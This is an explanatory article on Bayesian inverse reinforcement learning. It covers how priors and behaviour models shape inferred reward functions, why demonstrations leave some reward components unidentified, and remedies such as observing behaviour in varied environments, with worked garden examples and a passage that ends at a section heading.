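# How sensitive inferred reward functions are to prior assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning

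## How Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone values from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the algorithm starts with recorded behaviour and infers the reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998, although control engineers had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s as "inverse optimal control".

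Inferring a reward function is useful in practice because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. A reward for matching the speed of the traffic leaves out how much room to keep in front and behind. Recordings of drivers who merge well are easier to get. Engineers have used an expert's flying to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list newer uses in Google Maps and in cars that drive in heavy traffic. These applications only require the resulting behaviour to be good. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers who want to learn what a person or an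 animal wants need the inferred reward function itself to be correct.

Most large applications of inverse reinforcement learning produce a single reward function. The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, produces a probability distribution over all candidate reward functions. The analyst must supply a prior (a distribution over reward functions before any behaviour is observed) and a behaviour model (an assumption about how the demonstrator's values relate to their actions). Neither comes from the observed behaviour, and the inferred values can depend on both.

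### States, actions and rewards

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each moment the demonstrator, the person or agent being observed, is in some state s and picks an action a. The environment dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that the next state is s′. For someone crossing a garden, the state is roughly their position, the actions are the steps they can take, and the dynamics include the chance of slipping off a wet stone into the flower bed. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function R assigns each state (in some versions, each state-action pair) a number that measures how much the demonstrator values it.

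People care about later steps as well as the next one. The return of a sequence of states adds up the rewards along it and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R(s₀) + γ R(s₁) + γ² R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a; R), is the return the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. It obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation,

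Q(s, a; R) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′; R),

in which the sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Going from a reward function to its Q-values means solving this equation for every state at once. The usual name for that computation is planning.

In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, and has a record D of the state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), … observed from the demonstrator. The analyst must infer the reward function R from these.

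A reward function that is zero everywhere is useless, yet it fits any demonstrations because it makes every action optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy the key issue and used heuristics to pick one of the many reward functions that fit. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the output should instead be a probability distribution over reward functions. In their four-state example, the demonstrator keeps returning to one part of the map. A high reward at any of three states would explain this behavior, and the demonstrations don't show which is correct.

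### From a reward function to the probability of a choice

Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded actions if a given reward function R were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir construct this likelihood in stages, and each stage adds an assumption that doesn't come from the recorded data.

The first is planning, which turns R into Q-values. It requires a discount factor and the environment dynamics as the demonstrator believes them to be. A list of actions does not specify how much the demonstrator values future rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, note that an analyst who is unsure of the discount factor or the dynamics can put priors on them too. This represents the analyst's uncertainty, which fixed values would hide, but the priors are themselves additional assumptions.

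Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward rather than explore, and that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets them treat the recorded actions as independent once R is fixed, so the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. Someone who is still getting to know the garden breaks both assumptions, because they explore and change their policy as they learn.

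The last stage turns Q-values into choice probabilities. A perfect maximiser would never take a worse action, and a single slip in the record would then rule out the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir therefore let better actions be exponentially more likely. This is the Boltzmann model. In the normalised form that Choi and Kim (2011) use in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it reads

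P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; R)),

with the sum in the denominator running over all actions a′ available in s. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At β = 0 the choices are random; as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. For two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, a demonstrator with β = 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 95 per cent of the time.

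Adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the formula's result, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. Behaviour therefore carries information only about differences between Q-values in the same state. Ramachandran and Amir set β by hand, as the analyst's degree of confidence in the demonstrator. They justify the exponential form by saying that it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to reason with. Bajgar and colleagues still call the form standard in 2026, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) combines a close variant with a Gaussian distribution over reward weights, in a model where different demonstrators may want different things.

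### The prior, and the belief behind each choice of it

With a likelihood in hand, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the distribution over reward functions after seeing the record:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the prior. P(D) is the same for every R and only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. P(D | R) strictly also includes the probabilities of moving from state to state, but these do not depend on R, so they cancel.

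Ramachandran and Amir offer a short menu of priors and tie each to a belief about the problem:

- A uniform distribution on a box, with every state's reward somewhere between −Rmax and Rmax, is for the analyst who is "completely agnostic". Someone unwilling even to name Rmax can use a flat density over all real numbers, which is improper, meaning that it does not integrate to one.
- A Gaussian or a Laplacian distribution centred on zero suits problems where most states hardly matter. The two differ in how they treat exceptions. The logarithm of the Gaussian density falls with the square of the reward and that of the Laplacian with its absolute size, so the Laplacian is more at ease with a few large rewards among many that are close to nothing.
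- A Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the reward scale suits planning problems with a goal, where a few states are worth a lot and the rest very little.

All of these priors treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume no structure beyond what is known. But independence is itself an assumption, and often an odd one, since it means that learning a person dislikes one patch of lawn gives no information about the patch beside it. For dungeon adventure games, they instead use an Ising prior, taken from the physics of magnets, which correlates the rewards of neighbouring states. They report smaller errors with it than with the uninformed priors.

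An analyst can justify a prior for dungeons or route planning, but the justification comes from knowledge of those domains, not from the demonstrations.

### Sampling from the posterior

The posterior can be calculated directly when there are only a few candidate reward functions. But if each of a hundred states has its own reward, the posterior is a distribution in a hundred dimensions, with no formula for its mean. Ramachandran and Amir sample from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk designed so that, in the long run, the fraction of time it spends in any region equals that region's posterior probability.

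Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors. From the current vector R, it picks a neighbouring vector at random and computes Q-values for it. It moves there if the neighbour's posterior density is higher, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio of the neighbour's density to R's. The algorithm uses only this ratio, so it never has to compute P(D). Planning at every step takes the most computation. PolicyWalk reduces it by keeping the current best policy and updating it only when the new reward vector makes some other action better. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk converges quickly for the uniform prior on a suitably small box, but they give no such guarantee for the other priors.

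Later work mostly tries to reduce this computation. The sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) proposes Q-values and computes the rewards from them using the Bellman equation, which takes far less computation than planning. The 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues replaces random-walk sampling with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over Q-values, which lets it learn from the raw screen images of Atari games.

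Approximating the posterior can itself make the inferred reward depend on the prior. On 100 small simulated grids, the 90 per cent intervals from the 2026 method contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, while those from an earlier approximate method, AVRIL, contained it in 52 per cent. AVRIL has a tuning constant that controls how tightly rewards and Q-values are bound together. When this constant is too low, the posterior reverts to the prior regardless of the demonstrations. An analyst whose posterior barely differs from the prior should therefore check the algorithm before concluding that the demonstrations were uninformative.

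### From a distribution to a single answer

Most users want a single reward function or policy. The posterior mean averages the candidate reward functions, weighting each by its posterior probability. The posterior mode, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is the most probable candidate. The right choice depends on which kind of error the analyst wants to minimise. The mean minimises the expected squared error in the rewards, and the median minimises the expected absolute error.

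When the aim is to act on the demonstrator's behalf, errors in the rewards matter only through the policy they lead to. Ramachandran and Amir define policy loss as the gap between the value of the best policy for the true R and the value of the policy actually used. Their theorem states that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss. The value of the best policy for the true R does not depend on the policy used, so minimising the expected loss means maximising the return averaged over the posterior. For a fixed policy, the expected return from any starting state is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the dynamics. Averaging this sum over the posterior gives the same result as computing it with the mean reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest average return.

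Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every way of combining the losses from different starting states into one number, but their proof covers only the plain sum. The claim can fail for other ways. Suppose that two reward functions are equally probable and that there are two states with a choice to make. Planning with the mean reward yields a policy that loses 1 in one state and nothing in the other, whichever reward function is true. Another policy loses nothing under the first reward function, but loses 1 and 1.1 in the two states under the second. If losses are summed over states, the mean-reward policy is better, with an expected loss of 1 against 1.05. If only the worst state counts, the other policy is better, with an expected loss of 0.55 against 1. When losses are summed, the theorem is useful for judging sensitivity to the prior, because a change of prior alters the recommended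 policy only if it moves the mean reward far enough to make another policy best.

Choi and Kim prefer the posterior mode to the mean. In their example, a chain of five states has true rewards 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always heads for the far end. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean stays in the first state, while the optimal policy for the mode matches the demonstrator's. In their grid tests with a Gaussian prior, the mode also gave a smaller policy loss in all four cases where both methods ran. The differences ranged from large (0.16 against 2.21) to slight (0.77 against 0.90).

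This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns loss averaged over every reward function that the posterior still allows. Under some of those reward functions, the demonstrator's action is a mistake, so the policy with the lowest average loss may choose a different action. Ramachandran and Amir object to using the mode because posteriors in these problems usually have several peaks, and the tallest can represent the others poorly.

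The posterior mode also connects the Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's algorithm. When the demonstrator's whole policy is known, that algorithm looks for a reward function that makes the policy optimal and makes the demonstrated action beat the next-best one by as much as possible. With only these requirements, the rewards could grow without limit. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) show the two additions that prevent this: a cap on the size of each reward, and a penalty of λ times the sum of their absolute values, which favours reward functions that are zero almost everywhere. A Laplacian prior contributes a penalty of the same form to the logarithm of the posterior, namely the sum of |R(s)| divided by 2σ, where σ is the prior's width. Ramachandran and Amir state as a theorem that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the posterior mode under a Laplacian prior, provided that the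 demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully specified. They omit the proof. The penalties in the two objectives correspond term by term, but the parts that measure fit to behaviour look different.

Choi and Kim extend the idea to algorithms that work from sampled behaviour. They show that maximum margin planning, without its loss term, finds a posterior mode under a Gaussian prior, and that four other algorithms, including the popular maximum entropy method, do so under a uniform prior. Designers may have added a penalty only to keep the optimisation stable, without believing in the corresponding prior, but the inferred reward is the same as if they had believed in it. Describing an algorithm in non-Bayesian terms therefore makes its prior harder to see but doesn't remove the dependence on it.

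### The garden example

In an example small enough to work by hand, a garden has three surfaces to walk on: path, grass and gravel. Five times, a person reaches a spot where they can take either the path or the grass. Their choice doesn't affect anything that happens later, so the Q-value of each option is the reward of its surface. They take the path four times and the grass once. Gravel is never an option.

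The analyst considers three reward hypotheses. Under A the person values the path, under B they dislike the grass, and under C they like the grass. Each has a prior probability of one third, and β is 1.

| Hypothesis | Path | Grass | Gravel | Probability of choosing the path | Likelihood, relative to C | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: values the path | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 20.09 | 0.488 |
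| B: dislikes the grass | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.731 | 20.09 | 0.488 |
| C: likes the grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.024 |

Under A, the probability of the five choices is 0.731⁴ × 0.269, or about 0.077. Under C, it is 0.269⁴ × 0.731, or about 0.004. The ratio of the two is e³, or about 20.09. Because the priors are equal, the posteriors are proportional to the likelihoods, and dividing each relative likelihood by their sum, 41.17, gives the last column.

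A and B have equal posterior probability because the path's reward exceeds the grass's by exactly 1 under both, and the Boltzmann model depends only on that difference. The five choices therefore leave the ratio of their probabilities as the analyst's prior set it, and the posterior mode is a tie. The posterior mean reward is 0.488 for the path, −0.464 for the grass and 0 for the gravel. An assistant that plans with the mean would lay out a route over the path and, if the path were closed, would choose gravel over grass, even though the person has never been seen near gravel. This preference for gravel comes almost entirely from B, which gives gravel a higher reward than grass, while A gives them the same reward.

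The denominator of the Boltzmann formula changes with the reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir fold it into a single constant in their final expression for the posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the resulting formula an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. Applied literally to the garden, it gives A a posterior of 0.946, B 0.006 and C 0.047. Two hypotheses that predict identical behaviour get very different posteriors, and the one that predicts mostly walking on grass ranks above one that predicts mostly avoiding it. The normalised version is the one to use, and the figures in the table are based on it.

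These posterior probabilities also depend on modelling choices. The prior assigned one third to each of three hypotheses and zero to every other reward function, including any in which the person likes gravel, and no amount of observed behaviour can raise a probability of zero. The value of β was set to a round number. The 0.976 probability that this person does not like walking on grass therefore depends on these choices as well as on the five observations. The posterior probabilities might be different under another reasonable prior or behaviour model.

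## What demonstrations cannot settle, however many there are

The usual answer to worries about a prior is that enough data will overwhelm it, so two analysts who start with different priors and study the same long record should end up with nearly the same posterior. If the behaviour model is correct, this holds under two conditions. Each prior must give positive probability to the truth or, for a continuous parameter, to every neighbourhood of the truth. The parameter must also be identified, which means that different hypotheses about it predict different distributions of data.

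In the garden example, both conditions hold for C against the other two hypotheses. Suppose an analyst assigns a prior probability of 90 per cent to C and 5 per cent each to A and B. After the five recorded choices, the probability of C falls to 31 per cent, and after twenty choices in the same proportion it would be below 0.01 per cent.

The second condition fails for A against B. For any two reward functions R₁ and R₂ and any record D, Bayes' theorem gives

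P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If R₁ and R₂ lead to the same policy, the first factor on the right is 1 for every possible record, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that two such reward functions generate records with the same distribution, so no estimator that uses only the records can tell them apart.

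Each choice of the path multiplies the weights of A and B by 0.731, and each choice of the grass multiplies both by 0.269, so no number of these choices changes the odds between A and B. As the weight on C approaches zero, an analyst who started with equal weights on A and B will approach 0.5 on each, while one who started with odds of nine to one for A will approach 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. The posterior mean reward for gravel then exceeds that for grass by 0.5 for the first analyst and by 0.1 for the second. If the path is closed and walking round to the gravel reduces the reward by 0.3, the first analyst's assistant makes the detour and the second's crosses the grass.

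### Reward functions that lead to the same policy

A and B are a small example of a general problem. To describe it, let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the state the demonstrator leaves, the action they take and the state they reach. Three transformations of R matter.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, starts from any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and sets

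R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Redistribution over next states changes the rewards of individual outcomes but keeps the expected reward of every action:

Σ T(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′) for every s and a.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same constant: R′ = cR, with c > 0.

Suppose a garden has two states, a lawn and a terrace, and a person can stay where they are or walk to the other. Staying on the terrace gives them a reward of 1, and climbing to it gives −4. In this example, γ = 0.9, and Φ is 0 on the lawn and 10 on the terrace.

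| Move | R | R′, after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the lawn | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn to terrace | −4 | 5 |
| Stay on the terrace | 1 | 0 |
| Terrace to lawn | 0 | −10 |

Under R, the person values time on the terrace, whereas under R′ they value arriving, hate leaving and get nothing from being there. Climbing up and staying for good still has a return of 5 under both, from −4 + 0.9 × 10 under R and from 5 followed by zeros under R′. For any plan, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the −Φ(s) at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. All Q-values in a state therefore shift by the same amount, which doesn't change the Boltzmann probabilities.

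As an example of redistribution, suppose the steps to the terrace are slippery and the climb succeeds only half the time. A penalty of 4 for each attempt, whatever the outcome, has the same expected value as a penalty of 14 for succeeding and a reward of 6 for slipping back. The second description is bizarre, but we can't rule it out from the person's choices on these steps.

Doubling the rewards in hypothesis A doesn't change the ranking of options, but it raises the Boltzmann probability of the path from 0.731 to 0.881. An analyst who knows β can therefore infer the scale of the rewards from demonstrations.

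Skalse and Abate prove that this list is complete. Two reward functions have the same Boltzmann policy if and only if they differ by shaping and redistribution, and they rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The first result also holds for the maximum-entropy model (in full, maximum causal entropy), in which the demonstrator maximises reward plus α times the entropy, or randomness, of their choices. Kang shows that, with suitable constants, this model coincides with the dynamic discrete choice models that econometricians have fitted to people's decisions since the 1980s, so econometrics has the same problem.

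### The feasible set

The feasible set contains all the reward functions that explain the demonstrator's policy equally well under a given behaviour model. For the maximum-entropy model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write it down exactly. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward function of the form R(s, a) yields the policy π and has v as its value function, namely

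R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The demonstrator's policy determines the first term but gives no information about v. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 entries, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves 100 entries free, one for each state, even if the analyst knows the policy perfectly. The count is the same for the Boltzmann model.

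A and B fit this pattern. Subtracting 1 from A's rewards for path and grass gives B's, which amounts to shaping with Φ = 1 at the fork. The demonstrations also don't constrain the reward of gravel, because gravel was never an option and its reward therefore doesn't enter the likelihood.

An algorithm that returns one reward function must choose it from the feasible set by some convention. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods in effect make v constant, which treats the demonstrator as caring only about the next step. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose a member by least squares and prove that their estimate converges to it. They state that this selects a representative but does not remove the ambiguity. Econometricians often declare the reward of one action in each state to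 be known, for instance by setting it to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation because it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can represent. That is correct for the environment that produced the data, but when the analyst applies the reward function to a new environment, the results generally depend on whether the declared values are true.

Restricting the form of the reward can also shrink the set. If rewards depend only on the state, as in the simplest version of the problem, then for some dynamics the policy determines them up to a constant. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a neural-network method, is designed to use this by learning the reward and the shaping term as separate functions. Kang finds that the separation works only if the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and well visited, and training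 reaches its exact optimum.

Assuming that the demonstrator never errs increases the ambiguity, because a perfect optimiser's choices show which action is best but not by how much. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, the feasible set can then contain reward functions that rank policies differently even in the original environment.

### When the ambiguity does harm

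For Boltzmann and maximum-entropy demonstrators, every reward function in the feasible set ranks policies in the same order, as long as the dynamics, discount factor and options stay the same. An assistant that plans for the same forks between path and grass will do equally well with A or B. If the behaviour model is right, someone who only wants to reproduce or improve behaviour in a fixed setting can ignore the part of the reward that demonstrations don't identify.

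Checking whether two reward functions agree in this sense takes more than subtracting one from the other. R and 1000R are far apart and rank policies identically, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together and rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison"). Take all the reward functions that differ from R₁ by shaping and redistribution, choose the one with the smallest Euclidean length and rescale it to length 1. Do the same for R₂. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the results:

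d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖,

where s(R) stands for the standardised version of R. It is 0 when the two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. It also bounds, from above and below, the worst loss that can come from optimising one reward function when the other is true.

At the fork between path and grass, standardising only means subtracting the average and rescaling. A and B both become (0.71, −0.71), so the distance between them is 0, and the distance from either to C is 1. Adding gravel as a third option changes the choice the assistant faces but not the hypotheses. A becomes (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), B becomes (0.41, −0.82, 0.41), and the distance between them rises to 0.5.

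Changing the discount factor can cause similar errors. In the terrace example with γ = 0.5, climbing up and staying is worth −4 + 0.5 × 2 = −3 under R, so the person should remain on the lawn. Under R′, climbing is still worth 5. Changing the dynamics also reveals redistribution. If someone repairs the slippery steps so that every climb succeeds, then at the original γ of 0.9 the climb is worth −4 + 9 = 5 under the plain cost and −14 + 9 = −5 under the bizarre one.

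Skalse and Abate show that if the dynamics differ at all between the environment where the analyst learns the reward and the one where they use it, the feasible set contains reward functions whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless actions do not affect the next state.

The slippery steps show why this holds even for tiny changes. If we add K to the reward for succeeding and subtract K for slipping back, the two cancel at even odds. If the chance of success rises to 51 per cent, they add 0.02K to the value of an attempt, and K can be as large as we like. The theorem covers reward functions that nobody would believe. A prior that favours moderate rewards gives them little weight, so a small change in the environment will often do little harm in practice. But this depends on the prior, because the demonstrations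 fit a huge K just as well as a small one.

Economists care about this because they often want predictions for conditions that nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied so little, past behaviour alone couldn't show how drivers would respond to a lower one. Researchers instead inferred consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate the alternatives. For such a prediction to be reliable, the inferred preferences must be right, or at least the parts of them that affect how people respond to the new tax.

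### The part of a prior that data cannot revise

Statisticians worked out the general theory of such models before researchers applied it to inverse reinforcement learning. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that Bayesian analysis of an unidentified model is always possible if the prior is proper, meaning that it integrates to one. But the data are uninformative about some quantities, and the posterior for those quantities is identical to the prior.

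In the garden example, the probability of B rose from 0.333 to 0.488 only because B shares a policy with A, and both gained from C's decline. The probability of B given that either A or B is true was one half before the data and remained one half afterward. An analyst who checks for learning by comparing only the prior and posterior of B would mistake the rise for evidence that the person dislikes grass.

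It also matters that the prior is proper. Ramachandran and Amir allow a flat prior over all real-valued rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so under this prior the posterior density is constant along an infinite line and cannot integrate to one, however many demonstrations there are.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split the prior into two factors. In their terms, the data depend on a "reduced-form parameter", and the "structural parameter" that the analyst cares about is pinned down only to a set of values consistent with it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the policy π is the reduced-form parameter, the reward function R is the structural parameter, and the set is the feasible set. The prior then factors as P(R) = P(π) P(R | π), where π is the policy that R produces, and the posterior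 is

P(R | D) = P(π | D) P(R | π).

The record D appears only in the first factor, so the prior over policies is revisable and the prior over reward functions within a feasible set is not. In the garden, the revisable prior gave two thirds to the policy that favours the path and one third to the policy that favours the grass. The five choices changed these probabilities to 0.976 and 0.024. The unrevisable prior split the first policy's probability equally between A and B, and the choices did not change that split. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single revisable prior and allow every possible unrevisable prior, which produces a range of answers instead of one.

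Analysts rarely specify the two parts of the prior separately. They put a Gaussian or uniform distribution on the rewards, which sets both at once. Two priors can therefore assign the same probabilities to behaviour, fit every set of demonstrations equally well, and still lead to different inferred rewards.

Long records also make ordinary Bayesian summaries look more certain than they should. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, proved that in large samples the usual Bayesian credible sets leave out some of the values that the data allow, while classical confidence sets extend slightly beyond those values. In the garden example, suppose grass is worth g and the path g + 1, with a uniform prior on g from −1 (case B) to 0 (case A). After any number of choices between path and grass, the central 90 per cent credible interval for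 g runs from −0.95 to −0.05. It excludes both A and B, although each fits the data as well as any value inside the interval. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the credible set together with an estimate of the whole set of values that the data allow and information about the conditional prior.

### Observations that restore identification

The easiest remedy in the garden example is to observe the person at a different fork. If the person has to choose between grass and gravel, A predicts an even split and B predicts gravel 73.1 per cent of the time. Each choice of gravel multiplies the odds of B against A by 1.46, and each choice of grass multiplies them by 0.54. If the person took gravel seven times out of ten, the odds would change by a factor of only 2.2, so the analyst would still need more observations, but unlike the earlier choices, these do change the odds.

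Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If an analyst knows the policies that one reward function produces under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, they can recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a test. Writing the same reward with the formula for the feasible set in each environment, and setting the two expressions equal, gives one linear equation for every state and action. The unknowns are the two value functions, v₁ and v₂, which have 2|S| entries between them, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix of this system,

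[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ ], stacked over all actions a,

has rank 2|S| − 1. Here T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I is the identity matrix. The one missing rank is the constant that no behaviour can reveal.

The test assumes that the demonstrators share one reward function and follow the maximum-entropy model exactly, and that the analyst knows their policies and discount factors. It also needs accurate dynamics, because small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank of a matrix. A person who wants different things at work and at home would violate the first assumption, yet the method calls for data from varied settings like these.

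Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state. For example, a person may love or hate rain, but if nothing they do affects it, this preference adds the same amount to every option and never shows in their choices. This particular gap does not matter for planning unless the person gains a way to change the weather.

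These theorems assume that the analyst knows the policies. For a finite number n of demonstrations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared error in the reward falls in proportion to 1/n when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They weight the error in each direction by how strongly changing the reward in that direction affects behaviour. A direction that has no effect gets a weight of zero, so the guarantee holds even if the analyst never learns anything about it.

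Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch the demonstrator. Their algorithm first cycles through a list of available environments, then in each round picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. The worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For an environment outside the list, there is also a bias from directions of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations in the listed environments cannot reduce it. The proofs assume finitely many states, rewards linear in known features and a known rationality parameter. If the demonstrator departs from the assumed model, the bounds grow with the size of the departure.

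Their simulations suggest that variety matters more than careful selection when the environments are all about equally different from one another. After 100 demonstrations spread over ten such environments, the worst loss in 1,000 new ones was 0.029 for active selection without the initial cycle and 0.032 for taking the environments in turn, compared with 0.182 for staying in a single environment. Selection helped more when some environments were near-duplicates in what they revealed, and the corresponding losses were 0.126, 0.196 and 0.244. With 100 random mazes, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated demonstrator wandered at random there, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally.

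Watching other people can help the analyst infer rewards for states that a demonstrator never visits. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool records from many agents who want different things in the same environment and assume that their reward functions combine a few common components. Each agent can then leave some states unvisited as long as other agents visit them. In the garden, visitors who walk on gravel could help the analyst infer how the person who has never been near it values it, but only if that person's reward function combines the same components as theirs.

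## Priors meant to be neutral, and what changing the prior did in experiments

Analysts with no firm opinion about someone's values usually want a prior that favours nothing. Ramachandran and Amir offered the uniform distribution on a box for this purpose. But each reward function leads to a policy, so a prior over reward functions is also a prior over policies, and a flat prior over reward functions is usually not flat over policies. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove this for demonstrators who never err and for maximum-entropy and Boltzmann demonstrators.

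### What the uniform prior assumes about behaviour

For the demonstrator who never errs, the proof uses an environment with two states. In the first state, the demonstrator can stay or move to the second. The demonstrator can never leave the second state, and chooses between two actions there at each step. Each of the four actions has its own reward. Under the prior, the four rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

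If the person is very patient, with γ close to 1, the single reward for the walk hardly matters, so staying on the lawn is best only if the lawn has a higher reward than both benches. Under the uniform prior, each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying has a probability of one third and leaving two thirds. A full policy also specifies a bench, which makes four policies in total. A neutral prior would give each of them a quarter, but the uniform prior gives one sixth to each policy that stays and one third to each that leaves.

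The imbalance arises because one draw is compared with the better of two. With nine benches, the probability of staying would fall to a tenth. This probability also depends on the discount factor γ. With two benches it is 1/2 − γ/6, which is 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 1/2 for someone who cares only about the next step.

An analyst who picked the uniform prior in order to assume nothing has assumed that people tend to go where there are more options. That assumption is reasonable if the benches differ a lot, because a place with more to do is then more likely to contain something the person enjoys, but it is unreasonable if the benches are nearly identical.

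Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states instead of actions, which can rule out some behaviour altogether. Suppose a person moves between the lawn and the terrace, and can stay or switch at every step. Always switching is optimal only if the two places have exactly equal rewards, which has probability zero under the uniform prior. Lazzati and Metelli use this case to extend their result to state rewards.

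For Boltzmann and maximum-entropy demonstrators, a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1 favours people who are nearly indifferent. Suppose a person chooses between two options, with β = 1. The policy fixes the difference between the two rewards, so the reward functions that fit it form a line across the square of possible rewards. If the person chooses both options equally often, the line is the diagonal, with a length of 2 measured along one axis. If they choose one option twice as often as the other, the length falls to 2 − log 2, or about 1.31, so the prior gives that policy less weight. The prior also limits how strong a preference can be, because the two rewards cannot differ by more than 2. An analyst using it could watch someone choose the same option a thousand times in a row and still not conclude that they choose it more than 88.1 per cent of the time.

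Apart from such hard limits, these biases are in the part of the prior over policies, which data can revise. Enough demonstrations will correct them, so they matter most when there are few demonstrations.

Lazzati and Metelli also find a sense in which the uniform prior is neutral. If the environment dynamics are drawn uniformly at random, every deterministic policy has the same probability on average, because for each environment that makes one policy more probable there is another in which the actions have swapped roles. This result doesn't hold for the other two behaviour models, and an analyst usually works with one particular environment rather than an average over many.

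### A prior that gives every policy equal weight

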